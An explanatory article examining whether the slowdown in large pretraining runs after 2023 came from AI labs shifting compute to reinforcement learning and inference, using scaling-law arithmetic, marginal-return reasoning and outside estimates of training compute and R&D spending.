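# Did pretraining slow because labs moved compute to reinforcement learning and inference?

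## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference: what changed after 2023

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters). They take in text and produce more text. Building and running one takes a great deal of compute, meaning calculation on specialised chips such as graphics processors (GPUs). Developers can use that compute mainly for pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training; reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks; and inference, which is running the finished model. Until about 2023, developers made much of their progress through ever larger pretraining runs. From late 2024, the leading labs moved compute, staff and attention towards reinforcement learning and longer inference, while the gains from larger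 pretraining runs seemed to fade. Observers disagree about which of these developments caused the other.

### Pretraining

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a very large body of data. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but only continues whatever text it receives. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this stage as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, and regards most later techniques as ways to harness the resulting intelligence.

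Researchers evaluate a base model by its pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka explains the calculation. The model predicts each token in a text, and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the negative logarithms would be 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, and the loss would be their average, 1.46. A better model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities, so its loss is lower. For a fair test, the text must be absent from the training data, and two models' losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, tokenized the same way.

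The measure is valuable here because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining. Most other measures mix the two stages. A capability index, for example, combines many benchmarks into one score. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one, the ECI, and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. A finished model can score higher on such an index through better pretraining, better later training or longer thinking.

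Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training data, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is the final-run compute, meaning the compute used in the run that produced the released model. A lab's R&D compute is larger because it also includes earlier experiments and unsuccessful ones.

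### Reinforcement learning

Post-training covers all training after pretraining. Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) divides it into three methods: fine-tuning on example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards. In 2023, post-training added little to raw ability. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributed the model's exam results mainly to pretraining, and the base model did as well on average as the post-trained one on multiple-choice questions.

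In RL the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, describe a widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek used for its R1 model. One step, with invented numbers, goes like this:

1. The model receives a mathematics problem with a known answer.
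2. It writes 64 separate attempts, each with 10,000 tokens of working.
3. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a score of 1 or 0. Sixteen attempts are right, so the average is 0.25.
4. The algorithm changes the parameters so that the token choices in the 16 above-average attempts become more probable and those in the other 48 less so.

In this example, the model generates 640,000 tokens to obtain 64 scores, and a training run repeats the step over a great many problems. This is why Patel and AJ call RL "inference heavy". The update in step 4 uses about three times as many FLOP per token as generation does. But generation tends to take up most of the time on the chips, because a model must produce the tokens of an attempt one after another, whereas it can process a finished attempt all at once. Harder tasks make generation take even longer. Lambert cites a production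 run at Microsoft AI in which the median software-engineering attempt lasted 93 minutes and took 249 turns. In subjects without a checkable answer, the grader is often another language model, which also has to generate text.

RL also uses hardware differently from pretraining. A large pretraining run occupies tens of thousands of GPUs at once, usually in one place. Patel and AJ observe that in RL, a lab can generate attempts at several sites, on chips that would otherwise sit idle when customer demand is low.

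### Inference

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses when it answers. Producing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so test-time compute rises with the length of the output and the number of attempts. A reasoning model is trained with RL to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, and it can make good use of both longer outputs and more attempts.

The first prominent example was o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 74% on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing from 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. Accuracy rose steadily with both RL compute and thinking time.

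A lab pays for training once and can spread that cost over all later use of the model. But as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord emphasises in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer for as long as the model is in service.

### The pretraining scaling law

The case for large pretraining runs rests on a regularity that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured across models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Loss fell as a power of the compute spent on training:

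L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

Here L is the pretraining loss, C is the training compute (divided optimally between a larger model and more data), C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the text is split into tokens, and the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls. They found α to be about 0.050, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%.

Suppose a run of 10²⁵ FLOP reaches a loss of 2.00. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would reach 1.78, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would reach 1.59. The second improvement is slightly smaller than the first and uses ten times as much compute. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

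Later versions of the scaling law include a constant for the loss that more compute cannot remove. For GPT-4, OpenAI used L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is training compute, a and b are constants fitted to smaller runs (b is negative), and c is the irreducible loss, which remains because text cannot be predicted perfectly. Only the loss above c shrinks as a power of compute. The exact slope varies with the setting, and *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, recommends treating the law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

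The scaling law thus predicts diminishing returns at every scale. They did not stop OpenAI from using roughly a hundred times more compute for GPT-3 than for GPT-2, and roughly a hundred times more again for GPT-4. An explanation of a slowdown after 2023 therefore also has to identify what had changed by then. More compute may have become too expensive, returns may have fallen faster than the law predicts, or labs may have found a better use for the money.

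The curve could bend if data ran short. Kaplan and colleagues found that returns weaken when a developer enlarges the model without enlarging the dataset, and the supply of good text is finite. Otherwise, a lab can forecast a larger run's loss before paying for the run. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used as little as a ten-thousandth of its compute. It is harder to predict how useful a model with a given loss will be, and the GPT-4 Technical Report notes that certain capabilities remain difficult to predict.

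### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, and o1 followed in September 2024. That autumn, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, news outlets ran headlines that scaling was dead and that companies were no longer seeing enough return on larger pretraining runs. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, whose training centred on large-scale RL. In February OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger pretrained model that many people found disappointing. GPT-5 followed on 7 August 2025 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, the first such decrease in the series. In 2026 Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and by November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining picked up again over the same months. In *Interpreting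 a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

### Two explanations and a mixed case

According to the allocation explanation, pretraining slowed because labs put their compute, talent and attention where gains were easier to get. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, is quoted in Transformer as saying that pretraining "isn't dead" and is waiting for reasoning to reach the same kind of returns, where each further gain takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last. Raschka likewise says that pretraining never plateaued, but was "boring" while RL got most of the attention.

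A shortage of chips is part of the explanation, since a lab with unlimited hardware could have scaled pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference at the same time. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size the old trend implied for GPT-5, would have occupied around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve users and run experiments. It was also under pressure to release something better by the summer of 2025, and a reasoning model built on a smaller base model was feasible by then.

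The limit explanation is that larger runs had stopped giving worthwhile gains. This could be true even if the scaling law held, because loss could keep falling as predicted while each further drop added too little to what the model could do. It could also be true because loss had begun to fall more slowly than the law predicted. Supporters can point to GPT-4.5, which You believes OpenAI judged worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. They can also point to xAI's Grok 4, which according to Transformer had more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because models from different labs also differ in data and methods. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks xAI tried to "brute force" its way past the algorithmic work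 that other labs had done.

The explanations can also be true together. A lab deciding where to spend its next $100 million compares the gains from each option, and it may choose RL because RL got better or because pretraining got worse. Suppose $100 million of extra pretraining used to add five points on a capability index. If it still adds five and RL now adds fifteen, the lab moves the money to RL even though pretraining returns haven't fallen. If pretraining now adds only one point and RL adds three, the lab also moves the money, but it wouldn't have done so if pretraining still added five. In this second case, the reallocation is real and weaker pretraining returns caused it. An outsider who sees only the budgets cannot tell the two cases apart.

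| Evidence | Allocation | Limit | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spent | Pretraining runs stop growing while RL and experiments expand; few labs attempt much larger runs | Labs attempt much larger runs, then cut back | Labs attempt some larger runs, then shift to RL as its relative return improves |
| Pretraining loss | Flat while runs stay the same size; any larger run lands on the predicted curve | Larger runs miss the curve, or reach it and gain little capability | Falls with compute, but each drop buys less capability than before |
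| Order of events | Cheap RL gains come first, cutbacks in pretraining second | Disappointing runs come first, the search for alternatives second | Pretraining returns weaken, and labs move once RL offers more |
| Return to pretraining | Loss and capability improve roughly as the old trend implies | Little improvement unless the lab has new methods or data | Improvement resumes, at a higher price per gain than before |

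Some of these tests are weaker than they look. A flat loss from one release to the next fits every column, because a lab that does not train a larger model will not normally see a much lower loss, even if a larger run would have achieved one. Comparing loss with training compute would be more informative, but OpenAI's published chart has dates on its horizontal axis, which Raschka regrets. Release dates are also a poor guide to the order of events, since labs commit to a training run months before the public sees the model. Commentators disagree about that order. Ord writes that RL kept progress going after pretraining "had stalled", while Transformer writes that the discovery of cheaper methods helped bring on the pause. A successful return to pretraining is stronger evidence, but it counts fully against a limit only if the lab used much the same recipe with more compute. If the lab had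 found better data or algorithms in the meantime, the old recipe may well have hit a limit that the new one removed.

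## Why reinforcement learning offered cheaper gains

The allocation explanation rests on the economic argument that a lab with limited compute does best by spending each additional dollar on whichever use improves the model most.

### The condition on marginal returns

Suppose a lab spends P on pretraining and R on RL out of a fixed budget B, and the resulting model has capability V. As long as one more dollar of RL adds more capability than one more dollar of pretraining, the lab can get a better model at no extra cost by moving a dollar across. It should stop when the last dollar gains equally in both uses:

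∂V/∂P = ∂V/∂R, where P + R = B

Each side of the condition is a marginal return, the capability that one more dollar adds. Pretraining can therefore supply nearly everything a model knows and still be a poor use of the next dollar. The condition also applies to spending on experiments, which produce knowledge for later models, and on inference, which brings in revenue. Transformer cites an estimate that inference takes 44% of OpenAI's compute.

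Putting numbers on the condition requires some assumption about how capability grows with spending. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew describes a model's intelligence as log-linear in training compute, so that each equal step up takes the same multiple of compute. A simple version with two uses is:

V = a ln P + b ln R

Here a and b set how much capability the lab gains when it multiplies pretraining or RL, respectively, by a given factor. One more dollar adds a/P of capability in pretraining and b/R in RL, and these gains are equal when P/R = a/b. This simplified model helps explain how labs used to divide their spending. Until recently, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training.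 Under this formula, that split is best if b is a hundredth of a, meaning that multiplying post-training compute by a given factor adds only a hundredth as much capability as multiplying pretraining compute by the same factor.

The methods behind reasoning models raised b. Epoch AI judges that, from around September 2024, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. A lab that still had the old split might spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Tripling its pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling its post-training would give the same gain for another $4 million, so each extra dollar would achieve a hundred times as much if spent on post-training.

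### Epoch AI's account of GPT-5

Epoch AI uses an example to explain why GPT-5 needed less training compute than GPT-4.5. With the old methods, OpenAI might have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new ones, it could get similar performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The final run would cost $22 million instead of $202 million, or about a ninth as much.

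Post-training spending is the same in both cases, so the saving comes entirely from a better technique. The marginal argument applies when the lab decides how to improve the $22 million model. It could add back the missing $180 million of pretraining. If a tenfold increase is worth the same in either stage, it could instead get an equal gain by raising post-training from $2 million to $20 million, which costs a tenth as much. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as it could in the time available.

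The dollar amounts are illustrative. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 actually cost somewhat less than Grok 4, which it estimates cost around $500 million. Although the final run was cheaper, OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which estimates a "compute-equivalent gain", or the factor by which a lab would have had to increase an ordinary model's pretraining compute to match its reasoning counterpart. Epoch fitted a curve of benchmark scores against pretraining compute for a family of models, found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score, and divided that by the compute used to pretrain the ordinary model. For o1 against GPT-4o, the gain was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a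 set of PhD-level science questions. For Anthropic's models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10.

Several things could change that number a lot. The fits use few models, and the researchers had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. The gain also depends on the task. For one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was four times as large on competition mathematics as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, including a test of guessing where a photograph was taken.

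The comparison of $202 million with $22 million also leaves out the cost of longer thinking. In the Claude models, reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain, so if the total was tenfold, each supplied a factor of roughly three. Longer thinking makes every answer more expensive, so part of the apparent saving in training is spent later on inference. This weakens the claim that RL was ten times cheaper overall. It weakens the marginal argument much less, because that argument starts from a hundredfold difference and would hold even if the tenfold figure were far off.

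### Why OpenAI did not simply apply the new methods to GPT-4.5

OpenAI already had a very large base model, GPT-4.5, by February 2025. If a few million dollars of RL could improve a model so much, applying it to GPT-4.5 should have produced a better model than applying it to a smaller one.

Epoch AI's first reason is that OpenAI could not easily wait for another long development cycle, and RL fitted a short one. Many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023, GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at it, and Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that labs could improve reasoning in about six months, whereas a pretraining run occupies a whole data centre for months and the next run has to wait for a new data centre, which takes years to build. A lab therefore has to buy pretraining in large blocks, well in advance, rather than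 one dollar at a time as the marginal condition assumes.

Larger models also made RL experiments more expensive. Developers learn how to do RL largely by trial and error, and each trial means running the model through many tasks. A model with ten times as many active parameters needs about ten times the compute for every token it generates. If a research team needed 50 trial runs at $100,000 each on a small model, the same runs on the larger model would cost $50 million instead of $5 million, and would probably take longer. Skipping the trials would have been risky. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, who works on RL at Anthropic, as saying that a lab wants to be sure it has "algorithmically got the right thing" before it commits to a large run.

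OpenAI could instead have kept the smaller model and given it enough RL to match GPT-4.5's total training compute. Epoch AI points to a shortage of training tasks as the obstacle. People need time to design and collect hard problems with reliable grading, so more chips would not have produced them by August.

Serving cost is the least certain of the reasons. tmychow notes in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that GPT-4.5 did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that was 50 times cheaper. Training GPT-4.5 to write long chains of thought would have made each answer even more expensive. But OpenAI could have trained a smaller model to imitate the large one, a technique called distillation, and Epoch AI says it is unclear how much serving cost mattered.

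These reasons are plausible and fit together, but Epoch AI inferred them from outside OpenAI and hedges them accordingly. OpenAI's releases would have looked the same if it had tried extensive RL on GPT-4.5 and found the improvement disappointing.

### Amodei's version

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar argument in January 2025 in the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He describes three processes. The first is scaling, in which more training gives steadily better results. For example, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. The second is a steady fall in the cost of reaching a given level of performance, which he guesses is about fourfold a year. The third is that developers occasionally find something new to scale.

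RL on chains of thought was the latest example of the third process. Every company still had a small budget for it, so spending "$1M instead of $0.1M" was enough for huge gains. In his pretraining example, going from 40% to 60% costs another $90 million. The RL step costs a hundredth as much, which happens to be the same ratio as in Epoch AI's example, though he does not claim that the two gains are equal.

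It is unclear whether Amodei's RL figures describe any real model, as Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* points out, but their size is plausible. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* estimates that the RL stage of DeepSeek's R1 cost about $1 million, when leading labs were often spending tens of millions on pretraining a single model. Amodei was also arguing that the United States should keep restricting chip exports to China, and a cheap early stage of RL helped him explain R1 without conceding that chips had become less important.

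Amodei argues that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend more on it, because a more intelligent model is so valuable that they put every saving into making one. This seems to conflict with OpenAI using less compute for GPT-5's training run than for GPT-4.5's. But his argument still holds if OpenAI put the savings into experiments, as the rise in its R&D spending suggests.

### How long the bargain could last

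Amodei called early 2025 a "crossover point", when several companies could temporarily produce good reasoning models because the reinforcement learning stage was still cheap. He expected them to quickly raise spending on it to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

OpenAI's o3 came four months after o1 and used ten times as much training compute, which Epoch AI takes to mean RL compute. If post-training spending started at $2 million, or 1% of a $200 million pretraining budget, and kept growing tenfold every four months while pretraining spending stayed the same, the two would be equal after eight months.

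| Months from start | Post-training cost | Extra cost of tripling it | Rise in total training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 million | $4 million | 2% |
| 4 | $20 million | $40 million | 18% |
| 8 | $200 million | $400 million | 100% |

If RL compute grows tenfold every four months and each tripling brings the same gain, the gain per dollar falls a hundredfold in eight months. By then RL uses as much compute as pretraining, so tripling it costs as much as tripling pretraining. RL compute also can't keep growing that fast, because that is a thousandfold a year, while total training compute at the frontier was growing about fourfold a year. Once RL makes up a large part of the total, its growth has to slow to roughly that of the total.

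How soon RL compute matches pretraining compute depends on where RL starts. Epoch AI estimates that R1's RL stage used about 20% as much compute as the pretraining of its base model. From that level, RL would catch up in less than three months. From 0.1%, it would take a year. If pretraining compute also grew fourfold a year, the eight months in the table would become about ten.

RL was taking longer to reach parity than the table implies. If RL compute had started at 1% with o1 in September 2024 and grown tenfold every four months, OpenAI would have reached parity in May 2025. Yet in September 2025 Epoch AI still thought growth at this rate could last perhaps another year. Either RL compute had started lower or it had grown more slowly. Too little is public about the RL compute of o1 and o3 to tell which.

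RL could also have become expensive before it reached parity with pretraining. Labs might run out of suitable problems, or need so many experiments that the final run is a small part of the total cost. The easy improvements were running out as well. McGrew gives the example of tool use. OpenAI knew while training o1 that it wanted the model to use tools as it reasoned, and took about six months to get this working and release it in o3. He expected the next steps to be much less obvious. By November 2026, Lambert was comparing post-training to pretraining at the start of 2023, in that fewer and fewer groups had the resources to do it at the frontier.

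Long chains of thought are another reason to return to larger base models. A 100-billion-parameter model that takes 10,000 tokens to reach an answer uses about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A model three times the size that takes only 2,000 tokens uses 1.2 × 10¹⁵. tmychow argues on these grounds that a bigger, smarter model will eventually be cheaper to serve. tmychow also argues that pretraining improves a model across many subjects at once, whereas a lab has to pay for RL for each domain separately.

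### Whether pretraining returns had fallen

The marginal argument gives labs a good reason to move compute to RL, but we can't tell from the move alone whether pretraining returns had fallen. Under the formula above, a lab with $200 million in pretraining and $2 million in RL should move money to RL whenever a is less than 100 times b. This holds if a and b are equal, if pretraining returns have halved, and even if they are ten times as high as RL's.

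Other causes could produce the same shift. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would give labs an incentive to get more out of RL. In that case, labs would move money to RL because of the limit, regardless of the returns.

This still moderately supports the allocation explanation, because GPT-5 can be explained without assuming that pretraining failed. But McGrew's remarks show how easy it is to confuse the two explanations. He says that pretraining is "hitting diminishing returns", which sounds like the limit explanation, but he attributes this to the log-linear relationship that had held all along. On his account, the next gain from pretraining required much more compute, at a time when reinforcement learning could deliver a gain with less.

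A more direct test is whether GPT-4.5 performed as well as its size implied. tmychow fitted benchmark scores against pretraining compute for eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months of one another, and extended the trend to GPT-4.5, assuming it used ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend. This is fairly weak evidence against a sudden collapse in returns to pretraining, because the scores also reflect post-training. OpenAI had two more years to improve its post-training after GPT-4, and those improvements could have hidden a weaker contribution from pretraining.

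The formula also treats the two stages as independent, which they probably are not. tmychow cites evidence from open models that RL works much better on models with more pretraining compute. If so, each increase in RL makes a better base model more valuable, and labs should return to pretraining even before a gain from RL takes as much compute as the same gain from pretraining. The faster fall in OpenAI's loss, which Cotra and Denain date to early 2026, fits that expectation, but new data or algorithms could also have caused it.

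## How much compute the training runs used, 2023–2026

The largest pretraining runs grew roughly tenfold between GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, and the biggest runs of 2024. They then seem to have stopped growing for most of 2025, even though the labs' total compute kept rising fast. Nearly all these figures are outside estimates. The big labs usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

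### Estimating a run from outside

If a developer publishes a model's parameter count and number of training tokens, anyone can estimate its training compute at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Otherwise, estimators multiply the number of chips by the length of the run, the peak speed of each chip, and utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed achieved in practice.

For GPT-4, Transformer cites leaked data pointing to about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at most, and large training runs typically achieve about a third of the peak:

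25,000 chips × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × ⅓ ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI had better evidence about the data centre used for GPT-4.5 than about the model. It used satellite images of Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third-party estimate to estimate that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, the chip that succeeded the A100 and is about three times as fast. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, the two low figures give 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the two high figures give 4.7 × 10²⁶. The likely range is somewhat narrower, because reaching either end would require both inputs to be at their lowest or both at their highest.

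Estimates for xAI are rougher. Observers generally assume that xAI trained Grok 3 on about 100,000 H100s, which would come to 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP over three months, or up to twice that if xAI used less precise arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $500 million, which would buy 250 million H100-hours at $2 each, or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Transformer reports that some people credit xAI with a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but calls this dubious and cites other estimates closer to 10²⁶.

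Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while still training it, and published the main figures. With 288 billion active parameters and more than 30 trillion tokens, the run needed at least 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The firmest information for 2026 is an upper limit on training compute that Anthropic disclosed in December for most of its models that year. Vladimir Nesov, a forum writer who models AI hardware, guessed how much compute individual Claude models used in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

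| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 | leaked chip count and duration |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1–5 × 10²⁵ | 0.5–2.5 | range assumed by Epoch AI |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | about 3 × 10²⁶, perhaps double | 15–30 | assumed cluster and duration |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1–5 × 10²⁶ | 5–25 | cluster and duration from Epoch AI |
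| Llama 4 Behemoth | announced April 2025 | at least 5 × 10²⁵ | at least 2.5 | Meta's parameter and token counts |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 3 × 10²⁶ (10²⁶ to 10²⁷) | 5–50 | cost from Epoch AI; range from Transformer |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | below 25 | judgement of Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | 2025–2026 | about 7 × 10²⁵ | 3–4 | Nesov's guess |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | below 10²⁶ | below 5 | Anthropic's statement |
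| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ | 15 | Nesov's working assumption |

The figures cover the whole final training run, including reinforcement learning (RL) where the estimator counted it. RL hardly affects the GPT-4 figure, but it matters a great deal for Grok 4, which xAI presented as having used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. If half of Grok 4's 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP went to RL, its pretraining run was no larger than Grok 3's, and no pretraining run in the table from after February 2025 was clearly larger than the earlier ones.

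### The largest models were not the best ones

Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year. It also found that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years since GPT-4, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. A threefold rise over that period is growth of about 55% a year.

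Both findings can hold because they describe different models. The fivefold trend follows whichever model used the most compute, however well it performed. In 2025 that meant models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, while smaller models matched or beat them on many tasks. Epoch's own example is Behemoth, which it counts as having passed three times GPT-4's compute without clearly outperforming the best models from competing labs. (Meta's published figures give a minimum slightly below that line, so Behemoth is a borderline case.)

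A lab could stay at the frontier with a smaller run because training methods were improving. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) estimates that a model of given quality becomes about three times cheaper to develop each year. At that rate, a run in late 2025 using three times GPT-4's compute would be equivalent to one using nearly 50 times GPT-4's compute with 2023 methods. A lab that enlarged its runs fivefold a year over the same two and a half years, without improving its methods, would reach 56 times GPT-4's compute.

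Even the largest runs had fallen behind the fivefold trend by the middle of 2025. Growth at that rate from GPT-4's release would have produced a run of about 10²⁷ FLOP by August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. The central estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 are about a third of that. The shortfall doesn't prove that the trend broke, because Epoch fitted it over many more years and GPT-4 may have been ahead of it. But Josh You told Transformer that he did not expect a 10²⁷ FLOP run until 2027. If he is right, the largest runs will have grown two- to threefold a year since GPT-4.

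You's arithmetic also shows why GPT-5, released less than two and a half years after GPT-4, could not have continued the pattern of a hundredfold increase in compute with each GPT generation. A hundredfold increase every two years requires compute to grow tenfold each year, which he calls unrealistic. Over three years, it requires nearly fivefold annual growth, which he thinks is ambitious but perhaps feasible.

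The size of a lab's biggest run is also a poor guide to its total compute. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI may have had a narrow lead in total compute, Anthropic was almost certainly well behind it, and xAI (later SpaceXAI) was probably fifth among the five leading labs. Yet xAI trained some of the largest models of that year, while OpenAI's main release was smaller than its predecessor. xAI had fewer users to serve and put a larger share of its chips into single runs. According to Transformer, its Colossus data centre in Memphis was also thought to be the only single site big enough for a 10²⁷ run. Other labs would have had to link several sites, which is less efficient.

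### Most development compute goes to experiments

A final training run accounts for a small part of what a lab spends on developing models. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending using reports by The Information and The New York Times on financial documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute for training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it put the research compute bought in 2024 at $2 billion. It then added training and research together, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them, and got $5 billion of R&D compute.

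Epoch next estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, a period chosen to allow for the delay between training and release. These models included GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, the first version of o3 and the video generator Sora Turbo. The rest of the $5 billion must have gone to other development work, including the smaller "derisking" runs that a lab uses to test a recipe before committing to it.

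GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the cost of the final runs. Epoch's inputs imply that it cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, with a middle value of about $400 million. Even if every model in the list cost as much as the high estimates allow, at $3 per H100-hour, the final runs would total a little over $2 billion, well under half of R&D compute. With the middle values, they come to about a tenth.

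The accounts behind this arithmetic are uncertain. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of that year are projections. The inference figure presumably excludes Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch obtained the experiments figure by subtraction, so that figure covers everything that did not end in a release. If OpenAI had trained a very large base model in 2024 and shelved it, the cost would be counted as experimentation.

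OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise to $9 billion in 2025, and most of that increase must also have gone to something other than GPT-5's final training run.

For other companies, Epoch AI has compiled the split between developing models and serving them. Its Anthropic figures come from press reports of near-final projections. Its figures for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai come from the documents they had to publish before listing their shares in January 2026.

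| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Companies with more customers have to spend a larger share on inference, and Anthropic's sales grew very quickly in 2025. Transformer's 44% figure for inference at OpenAI is much higher than the 26% in these accounts for 2024. The estimates may cover different periods or count Microsoft differently.

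Total spending has grown several-fold since then. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending was growing about threefold a year, and the company had committed to about $50 billion for 2026. These totals include both development and serving users.

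Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that labs regularly report how they allocate compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that in one week of July, safety work took about 6% of its R&D compute and research led by AI about 12%. These figures cover only R&D compute, so they don't show how much compute served customers, and they don't separate pretraining from RL.

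### Reinforcement learning's share depends on the unit

Developers who disclose RL's share of a training run measure it in FLOP, GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) or money. That share looks considerably larger in GPU-hours than in FLOP.

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because most of its time goes to generating text one token at a time. For each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and the arithmetic is so brief that the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. In pretraining, the chip uses each reading of the parameters for thousands of tokens at once. A lab can narrow the gap by generating many attempts together, but some attempts finish long before others, which leaves chips underused. Chips may also sit idle while a program tests the model's code.

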